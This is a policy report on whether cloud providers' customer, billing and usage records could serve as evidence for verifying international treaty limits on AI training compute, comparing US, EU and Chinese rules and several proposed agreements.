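# Cloud customer records as evidence for verifying international limits on AI training

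## What would states have to verify, and why look to cloud companies?

An international limit on AI training would be an agreement in which states ban training runs above a certain size or require one another to declare them. No such agreement appears to be in force. If states signed one, each would want evidence that the others were complying, and some of that evidence might come from cloud companies. A compute provider is a company or public body that operates data centres and lets others use the chips. For commercial reasons, it keeps records of who its customers are and how much computing each of them used. A foreign inspector might be able to use these records too, but how much she could learn depends on what she has to check.

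### Chips, time and the size of a training run

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets the parameters. The developer starts with random values, feeds the model a batch of text, and measures how far its predictions are from the real continuation. The developer then calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch. A large run goes through this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

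The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition, say, or a multiplication) on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a training run at

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. An invented but realistic model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

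An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. Developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and each other. At that rate, one chip would take more than 4,000 years to complete the example run. Developers therefore split the work across thousands of chips, which exchange partial results over a fast network at every step. With 20,000 H100s, the run would take about 87 days.

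The second calculation matters more to an outsider. Someone who cannot see the model or the training text cannot count parameters and tokens, but can still estimate the size of a run from the number of chips, how long they ran and their speed. Compute providers bill for the number of chips and the time they run.

If a developer owns its chips, there may be no outside customer and therefore no customer record. A developer can also rent chips, including from abroad, and the provider then has to know whom to charge, for how many chips and for how long. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* described the new measures as reaching overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. The restrictions were meant to deny access, not to verify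 a treaty, but a provider can only turn a customer away if it knows who the customer is, so both purposes depend on the same customer records.

The bill doesn't reliably show what the customer used the chips for. Once a model is trained, the developer runs it to answer users' requests, often on the same type of chip. An invoice for 20,000 chips rented for three months can look much the same whether the customer trained one very large model, trained ten smaller ones or kept a chatbot online.

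### What counts as a violation, and who is checking

A cap forbids training runs above a threshold, while a duty to declare allows them if they are reported. Under a duty to declare, an inspector can check whether a rental big enough for a large run has a matching declaration, and ask for an explanation if it doesn't. Under a cap, there may be no declaration to match, since nobody declares a forbidden run, so the inspector has to establish that a big rental was not used for one big run. That requires knowing how the customer divided up the chips, which an invoice may not show.

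It also matters a great deal whether inspectors work for the government of the country they are inspecting. A domestic regulator can order a company to hand over its files, inspect its machines, and go to court if the files are false. In an interview for The Indian Express, *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao said that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public. He contrasted this with a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, to place independent evaluators inside AI laboratories with continuing access while a model is in training. As Zhao describes them, neither scheme gives a foreign government a way to check what AI companies are doing.

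In an agreement between rival states, the state hosting a data centre may itself want to hide a violation. It may own the cloud provider or be able to tell it what to write in its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires verification methods to work even against states determined to conceal a violation, without exposing models, data or code to theft. Foreign inspectors cannot force anyone to let them in, but the treaty could make refusal a procedural breach. Other parties could also presume that a state that refuses is hiding something, as Baker and colleagues note happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

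### Three things an inspector would need to know

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the US research organisation RAND, divide verification into checking declared uses of AI chips, which a state or company has reported itself, and ruling out undeclared ones. Their working paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, had not yet been formally peer reviewed, and covers only uses of thousands of chips over multiple months. For declared uses, the inspecting party has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as declared and have the properties the rule requires. For a training limit, that property is the size of the run. To rule out undeclared uses, the inspecting party has to confirm that declared work accounts for all the activity in the data centres it knows about, and that nobody is hiding other data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

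Suppose a state declares a single data centre with 50,000 H100s. It reports that one developer used 20,000 of them for 87 days on the example run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the other 30,000 served finished models to the public. The declaration could be false in three ways. The developer may have got more work out of its 20,000 chips than the state reported. It may also have used some of the other 30,000 for the run. Or the state may have a second data centre that it did not declare.

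Customer records are most directly relevant to the 30,000 chips. The provider's records should assign every hour of each chip's time to a customer or mark the chip as idle or out of service. If the named customers account for only 25,000 chips, the inspector can ask specifically about the other 5,000. This method, called compute accounting, checks whether declared uses explain all the time available on known chips. It fails if the records are false or if two apparently separate customers are really one.

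An inspector can learn less from the records about the developer's own run. She can compare the declared number of chips and days with the number billed, and calculate that 20,000 chips running at full speed for 87 days in that number format could not have exceeded about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That maximum is two and a half times the declared figure, so the developer could have substantially understated its computation without contradicting the invoice. The invoice also doesn't prove that the chips were used for training.

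For hidden data centres the records are close to useless, since a provider whose existence is secret hands over no files.

Baker and colleagues recommend six main verification methods, and cloud companies' customer records are not among them. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power consumption. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues say each method could verify compliance on its own if fully built. But many of the technologies do not exist yet, and they expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The methods based on people need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work if staff were loyal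 or frightened.

The practical reason to look at customer records is that cloud providers already have them. The records are weaker evidence than a well-built monitoring device would provide. They seem closest to what Baker and colleagues call supplements, such as satellite images, which could strengthen the main layers of verification without replacing any of them. Even perfect verification would show only whether a state had kept to the treaty's limit. Baker and colleagues also point out that whether training below that limit is safe is a separate question.

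### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far discussed something more modest than a training limit. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI, but by mid-September there had been little progress, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A first session followed within days as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry expected the follow-up to go through the same trade channel.

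According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also promised a meeting by November.

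An incident channel lets one government tell another that something has gone wrong, for example that an AI agent has broken into a computer system across the border. It involves no inspection, but a government still cannot pass on information that its own companies do not have to give it, and an exchange of compute records would have the same problem. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

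The expected agenda for the US-China talks in November did not include a cap on training either. In early October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuantantian), a Chinese social media account with links to state media, named three possible topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a common system for grading AI risks, the scope and deadlines for reporting incidents, and a wider international framework in which more countries would have a voice. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

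Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. This is the meeting's most substantive AI commitment, but it appears in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

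The dialogue promised in September seems to have been a separate event. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave its date as 27 November, with preparations handled through the trade channel. It is unclear whether that session took place or what it produced.

### Amodei, Sacks and the claim that nobody can verify

In mid-September, before the Washington summit, Amodei published an essay calling for AI development to slow down for safety reasons. The Associated Press quoted him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's purchases of advanced chips. Asked about the summit, he described a "speed limit" on AI progress as a longer-term aim and thought agreeing on one would probably be very difficult.

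In September, David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, rejected the idea of slowing down in return for a Chinese commitment that the United States could not check. He said on Fox News that China had already refused to slow down and that, unlike in the nuclear stand-off with the Soviet Union, it would be impossible to check whether Beijing kept a promise: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He did not object to talks themselves, which he had called worth exploring in May, though he expected limited results (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*).

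It is hard to dispute that if one side slows down and the other only pretends to, the honest side loses ground. Baker and colleagues start from the same worry, but they disagree with Sacks about whether the problem can be solved. They think states could eventually become confident in verification if the research gets done, and that some of the methods that rely on people could offer a degree of assurance fairly soon. Sacks is right if he means that nobody has a tested system ready to install in Chinese data centres today. "Impossible" is a much bigger claim, and the Associated Press article gives no argument of his for it. The article quotes Amodei on why China's cooperation is necessary, but not on how anyone would check it.

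The distrust is mutual. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Before the summit, Yuyuantantian argued that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules bind its own model companies. If an American inspector asked for a Chinese cloud company's customer records, China would probably ask for American cloud companies' records in return.

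## What do compute providers record, and what must they report today?

If the developer in the example rented the 20,000 H100s it used for 87 days, the provider will have extensive records of the rental, most of them created to bill the customer, catch fraud or diagnose machine failures. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed public description of such records. It draws on the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

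### What the file contains

Providers hold customers' legal names, e-mail addresses, bank and tax details, sometimes a government-issued identity document, and technical traces such as the IP addresses customers log in from. An inspector can use these records to identify whom to question and to help work out whether two rentals belong to the same customer, which compute accounting depends on, but they don't show whether the customer trained a model. They are also the easiest part of the file to fake. Heim and colleagues note that customers can spoof much of this information, and a real company with real documents may still be a front for someone else. To find out, the provider has to identify the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients for this purpose. Such a report would be excessive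 for a customer renting a single chip, but it is more feasible for customers renting 20,000, because there are very few of them.

Billing records are much sturdier. The provider's own systems log which machines a customer had and for how long, by the second or hour for on-demand rentals and by the day or month for reserved ones. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these figures very difficult or impossible to alter. (The provider could still alter them, of course.)

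An inspector needs an agreed chip speed to calculate the most computation a customer could have done with a given number of chips and hours. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days if the developer gets 34 per cent of the chips' maximum speed. At the maximum of 10^15 operations per second used in the example, the same run would take about 38,000 chips. The difference presumably comes from a different assumption about the H100's maximum speed. Because of it, two honest inspectors could read the same invoice and disagree about whether the customer had enough computing power to break the limit.

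The provider also knows how it wired the chips together. A customer who orders tens of thousands of chips on one fast network is more likely to be training a large model than one who orders the same number scattered over a dozen sites. Network records show which machines could have worked on the same job, but not whether they did. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster. A chatbot exchanges data with its users all day, while a training run exchanges little data with anything outside the cluster.

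Power and performance measurements come closest to showing actual use. Providers routinely log electricity consumption and traffic between machines to keep their clusters working properly, and some also log how busy each chip is. During a large training run, the chips stay about equally busy for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns. If the logs showed the 20,000 chips working at 40 per cent of their maximum, the inspector could lower the ceiling from 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to 6 × 10^25, the amount the state declared. Electricity consumption alone is less accurate, because it does not rise in proportion to computation.

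It is less clear how reliably software can use such measurements to recognise training. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Telling whether a 20,000-chip job was training a model or serving a chatbot is a different task. Researchers in this field also mostly used data from jobs they ran themselves, probably under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial cloud. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. A false alarm would do more harm if it went to a rival government. A customer who wants to hide a run can also change its pattern, though this would probably slow the run.

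Providers do not normally keep or inspect customers' code and data. Without them, a provider cannot tell how many parameters a model has, what text it was trained on, or whether a job continued training a model from an earlier job. Providers promise not to look unless they need to do so to keep the cluster running or comply with the law, and customers with valuable models pay partly for that promise. Some newer chips can isolate a job so that the customer can prove one fact about it, such as which data it used, without revealing the rest. In 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial operation.

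### A duty borrowed from banks

When Egan and Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* in 2023, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before renting out advanced AI chips, so Chinese firms that could not legally buy the chips could rent them. Microsoft had already suggested borrowing the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks follow, and Egan and Heim worked out how such a scheme might operate.

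The provider would convert the chip-hours on each customer's bill into total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested a first threshold at about the compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Before a customer reached that threshold, the provider would have to establish the customer's legal form, directors and beneficial owners, check the answers against government registers, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training by a customer that had stated a different purpose.

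The provider would report customers above the threshold to the government only if they matched a "high-risk" profile, so many would go unreported. Customers would match the profile if they were on a sanctions list, had strong links to a country of concern, could not explain their funding or wanted far more compute than the leading models of the day required. That suits a government looking for foreign militaries, but an inspector checking a training limit would also need records of the other customers, because a reputable domestic AI company could violate the limit too.

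Egan and Heim also describe how bank customers got around the original rules. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. A developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts or providers. Each provider would then see an ordinary customer, and antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell one another. Regulators also failed to enforce the banks' reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

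*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Egan and Heim later wrote with six other researchers, gives compute providers four roles, or "capacities". The first, securing, means protecting models and data from theft. Record keeping means organising information about customers and their usage, which providers largely do already. Verification takes more effort because the provider has to test what a customer claims. If a developer says it trained several small models and no large one, the provider compares this with the actual usage and flags a mismatch. Enforcement means using the provider's control of the machines to slow a customer's access or cut it off, for example until the developer has notified the government of a large training run.

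A treaty inspector would most want the result of that verification step, because it addresses the question an invoice leaves open. Under this scheme, however, the provider answers to a domestic regulator. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider that is also the developer, or a close partner of the developer, has unusually strong incentives to collude in false reporting.

### American rules for foreign customers

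Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' existence and location to the federal government, and developers to report their large training runs. Cloud providers were to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 H100s at 10^15 operations per second each. A developer with the example's 20,000 chips would have been far below it and could still have completed a 10^26-operation run in about 145 days.

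In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the cloud provisions. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and report large training runs by foreigners to the department. Heim and colleagues report that critics thought checking every foreign customer would do little against cyber threats and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. The identity checks also rested on an order of January 2021, but the duty to report training runs came from Biden's order and lost its legal basis when that order was revoked.

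Congress has since considered using export controls to cover the same customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports at the Commerce Department, used to hold that renting out computing power was a service and therefore not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). It had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill sets no threshold for cloud customers. BIS would have to decide in later regulations which chips, customers and countries to cover, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains.

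BIS extended its controls to overseas data centres without the bill, through a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will give certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

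The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is tiny compared with a training limit, since 750 H100s would need more than six years to complete the example run. Because the threshold is based on speed, not total computation, a customer can cross it on the first day without training anything.

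To comply, a supplier has to find out who rents chips from the data centre it sells to. BIS expects it to obtain and keep records of the data centre's KYC checks, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before it ships anything. The supplier may have to look beyond the renters, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), because a permitted customer could rent the chips and then train a model for a Chinese company. The rule does not require the data centre to send BIS a regular list of its renters. BIS would see customer information mainly when someone applied for a licence or when it investigated a supplier.

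WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule, especially as BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act. BIS also maintains that a rule from October 2023 already covered these rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) predicts that this position will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. It could also discourage record keeping, because a provider that fears its old customer files will show it broke the law has little reason to preserve them beyond the legal minimum.

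An earlier BIS rule, from January 2026, comes closer to giving a foreign government cloud customer records. It sets conditions for licensing the export of some AI chips to China itself. The recipient must run rigorous KYC checks to keep prohibited users from getting remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026). The exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to an unofficial summary, PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. If the summary is right, a Chinese cloud company that buys chips under this rule has to accept that BIS will receive the names of its Chinese customers.

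Some information about cloud customers already crosses borders without a treaty. A data centre in Malaysia gives its chip supplier details of its customers because it wants American chips. China has no comparable leverage over American cloud companies, and neither BIS rule requires a provider to report an American developer's training run in an American data centre. Even the law on voluntarily reporting suspicious customers is apparently unsettled. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of the sponsors said the bill would give companies the legal clarity to do so.

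### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to report. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission if the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the act presumes "systemic risk". The notice is due within two weeks of when the company meets the threshold or knows that it will. The developer must also document the compute it used, and the Commission can request that record. The cloud company doesn't have to file a matching report, so the Commission has no independent invoice to check the developer's figure against. A developer that never offers its model in the EU doesn't have to notify the Commission.

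Article 78 of the EU act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. No such arrangement for training compute appears to exist, and the article gives foreign regulators no right to demand information.

Article 21 of China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires companies that sell cloud services to obtain customers' real identities, and to refuse service to those who will not provide them. The duty has no compute threshold, so it covers small customers as well as large AI developers. The provider keeps the information, and the police can obtain it when they investigate. On paper, Chinese providers have a firmer duty to identify domestic customers than American providers have under federal law. However, verifying a company's name does not identify its beneficial owner, and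 no published Chinese rule appears to require cloud companies to report how much compute a customer used for training. The real-name duty also includes no procedure for showing the records to a foreign government.

Malaysia, where many of the rented chips are located, plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such figures could help an inspector check how many chips a country has, but not who is using them.

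### What a treaty would have to add

Parties to a training limit would first have to extend reporting to more customers. The American rules concentrate on foreign customers, while an inspector in the United States would mostly want to know about American developers. The inspector would need a report on every user above the threshold, whether or not anyone considered that user risky. Companies that run their own data centres would have to produce equivalent records on themselves, as Heim and colleagues recommend for domestic regulation.

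The parties would also need a common threshold and a common way of converting chip-hours into FLOP. Existing thresholds measure different things. The EU counts the total compute used for one model, BIS counts the computing speed available to a group of companies, and Biden's order used one threshold of each kind. Using both kinds would help detect developers who split training between providers. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 87 days from one provider, then does the same at another to continue training the same model. Converted at 40 per cent of maximum speed, each bill comes to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the limit, but the model has received 1.2 × 10^26. A provider that also reported unusually fast use of compute would have drawn attention to the customer during the first rental.

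Someone would still have to link the two providers' bills to the same customer. Within one country, a regulator could collect reports from all providers and match them by beneficial owner. If the second provider were abroad, the two governments would need compatible ways of identifying companies, and at least one would have to share its information with the other.

Providers keep records for as long as the law or their own business requires. They may see no commercial reason to store detailed power and performance logs once the customer has paid, so an inspector who arrives later may find only the invoice. A treaty would need to set a minimum retention period and specify which measurements it covers.

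Finally, the treaty would have to give a foreign inspector or an international body the right to receive some of this information, despite laws that restrict disclosure abroad. The United States would have to let its own AI companies face a kind of scrutiny it currently demands of companies in China.

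## Do proposed AI agreements rely on compute providers?

Several groups of researchers have drafted international limits on AI training or worked out how states could check them. Most of their proposals would give compute providers some duties, but hardly any would make an agreement depend on what providers report. Almost all would send inspectors into the data centres.

### Eight proposals side by side

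*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that describe concrete verification or enforcement measures in substantial detail. It leaves out proposals that deal with institutions or put forward a single measure. One of the eight lists up to a hundred measures, so the paper merges similar measures into broader categories. A proposal gets a mark in a category if it contains at least one measure of that kind.

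Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, five include reporting of compute usage, and only two include KYC for compute providers: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Two proposals have neither KYC nor usage reporting. One of them, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), evidently doesn't treat customer records as indispensable, since it concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

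Koopmanschap and Barten class KYC as a form of authorisation, a way to decide in advance who may run what. They put usage reporting among the measures for ensuring that new chips end up under control. They put neither in their category for auditing declared training runs, which consists of cryptographic proofs of training and rerunning a declared job to see whether the result matches. On their reading, even the proposals that involve providers mostly use them to control access and track chips, and rely on other methods to prove how big a run was.

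The counts are rough, because the marks don't always reflect how much a proposal relies on customer records. Al Ramiah and colleagues want cloud providers to log all usage under each customer's verified identity and regulators to inspect the logs, yet their proposal gets no mark for usage reporting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gets no mark for KYC, but it does get one for restricting cloud access from countries outside the agreement, which a provider could hardly do without checking where its customers come from. The proposal by Baker and colleagues gets a mark for usage reporting, although customer records are not among its six main methods.

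Some of the eight proposals share authors or sources, so they are not eight independent opinions. Aaron Scher is the lead author of two of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from an earlier version of one of Scher's papers, and Koopmanschap co-wrote one of the proposals he compares. If a measure appears in five proposals, that shows it is familiar to a small group of researchers who read one another's work, but not that it works or how much each proposal relies on it.

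The comparison also covers only technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, though they acknowledge that these may cause trouble before the technical limits do. They don't examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is most of the difficulty in using customer records for verification.

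Sovereignty also matters for on-site inspections, the most popular measure. Seven of the eight AI proposals include inspectors, but that doesn't mean any government would let them in. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven, as Daley recalled in War on the Rocks in August 2026. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required such inspections.

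### What providers would have to do

Al Ramiah and colleagues give providers the most explicit instructions. A company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google would check who its large customers are and what they want the compute for, and report suspicious activity, much as in Egan and Heim's scheme. It would also have to confirm that each project meets safety rules, and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone it had not verified. Regulators would then audit the provider's files and systems and check its customers against international sanctions lists.

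Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that such duties can carry serious penalties, citing the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its KYC checks. But a foreign inspector who found inadequate customer records at a Chinese provider would have to ask the Chinese government to impose a fine.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that *A Narrow Path* combines know-your-customer (KYC) checks with usage reporting, licences for developers or users, and official approval before training starts. This combination could make the provider's job easier, because checking whether a customer holds a valid licence takes much less judgement than inferring from its electricity use whether it is training a model.

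Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States would rely much less on what compute providers report. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would move AI chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and would start by determining whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later take over some of this work. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep together chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

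Under this plan, a cloud company's data centres would become monitored facilities. Its customer records could still help inspectors work out whom to question, but inspectors who can see what the chips are doing have less need to infer it from billing records. This may be one reason so few proposals include know-your-customer (KYC) requirements.

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), proposes a treaty under which developers who train models above a compute threshold would face audits of the models, of their information security and of how they run their organisations. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The audits concern the developer, but a compute provider's records could show the auditors that a developer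 had crossed the threshold without telling anyone. The records couldn't show whether the developer's model was safe.

### Limits a thousand times apart

Four of the eight proposals specify a limit. The other four are mainly studies of verification and don't specify one. The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them, and adds the number of H100s needed to reach each ban's threshold in 90 days at the chip speed assumed for the example run.

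| Proposal | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Licence, approval or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none listed | about 3,200 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 320,000 |
| Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 320,000 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. They don't clearly propose it as the threshold for a ban, so the figure is less definite than the table suggests.

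The example run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under the two lower limits and would need a licence under the other two. A lower limit also makes more customers relevant. Very few customers could rent 320,000 H100s, and a provider would know a great deal about any that did. A customer renting 320 would stand out much less, and the new BIS rule on overseas data centres, with its threshold of about 750 H100s, would not cover it.

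Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Some existing models exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

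Their lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, at which a run needs approval and monitoring, would be very hard to enforce with customer records. Four H100s would reach it in about ten weeks. The 16 chips that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility would reach it in 18 days, though they would need about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. Regulators would therefore depend largely on developers' honesty in seeking approval for runs on such small clusters.

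*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal also limit computing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second, which equal the maximum speed of 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. The example developer, with 20,000 chips, would exceed the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* while staying well below its limit on total compute. A provider's records are most useful for speed limits because, as with the BIS threshold, checking compliance requires only a count of the rented chips.

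### Why a useful limit has to fall

States would limit compute because they care about what the resulting models can do. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, but so do better training methods and data. As methods and data improve, a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit allows increasingly capable models.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in models trained with 10^26 FLOP, and better methods halve the compute needed every year. (Both figures are invented.) Today a developer would need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. In five years it would need 1,000, and in ten years about 30. To keep preventing that capability, the states would have to lower the limit by a factor of about 1,000 over the decade.

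Each reduction would make more customers able to break the limit, and make a violation look more like ordinary business. Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size of training run each measure stops working, and expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. Monitoring known chips should keep working for smaller runs, because inspectors check each chip individually, but it gets more expensive as more people become able to break the limit. Provider records probably fall between the two, because the provider still has the bills but can't investigate every customer with 30 chips.

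Faster chips would let developers fit the same training run in a smaller building, and learning to train over slower connections would let them spread it across several sites. Both changes would make an existing limit harder to enforce, though neither would require lowering it.

Proposals differ on how often to revise the compute limit. Scholefield and colleagues found one that calls for a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revising the limit as often as every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, using interviews and whistleblowers to check that the research had stopped. Cloud providers' records would contribute little to that check.

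Frequent revisions to the limit would complicate the inspector's work, because a rental that was legal in March might be illegal in June. She would need to know when the run took place as well as how big it was. The case for lowering a limit over time is strong, but it doesn't settle where to start, and published thresholds have not fallen steadily. In 2023, Miotti and a co-author wanted regulation to begin at 10^21 FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues, while *A Narrow Path* begins it at 10^25.

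### Warning instead of a cap

Daley describes an agreement that would rely more on provider records. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on the chips covered by the agreement. They could train models of any size as long as they did this and allowed monitoring.

National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, in which later changes leave a trace. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive narrowly specified records or reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, which is an inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a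 serious breach and what the consequences would be.

This makes the provider's records a regular source of evidence and keeps inspectors in reserve. Daley can give the records that role partly because the agreement is weaker than a cap. Each side gets a warning of what the other is building and gives up comparatively little in return, though Daley worries about what else the records might reveal. The falling limit also matters less for a warning system. If states set the threshold too high, they would lose some notice of each other's plans, but they would not have been relying on the threshold to prevent anything.

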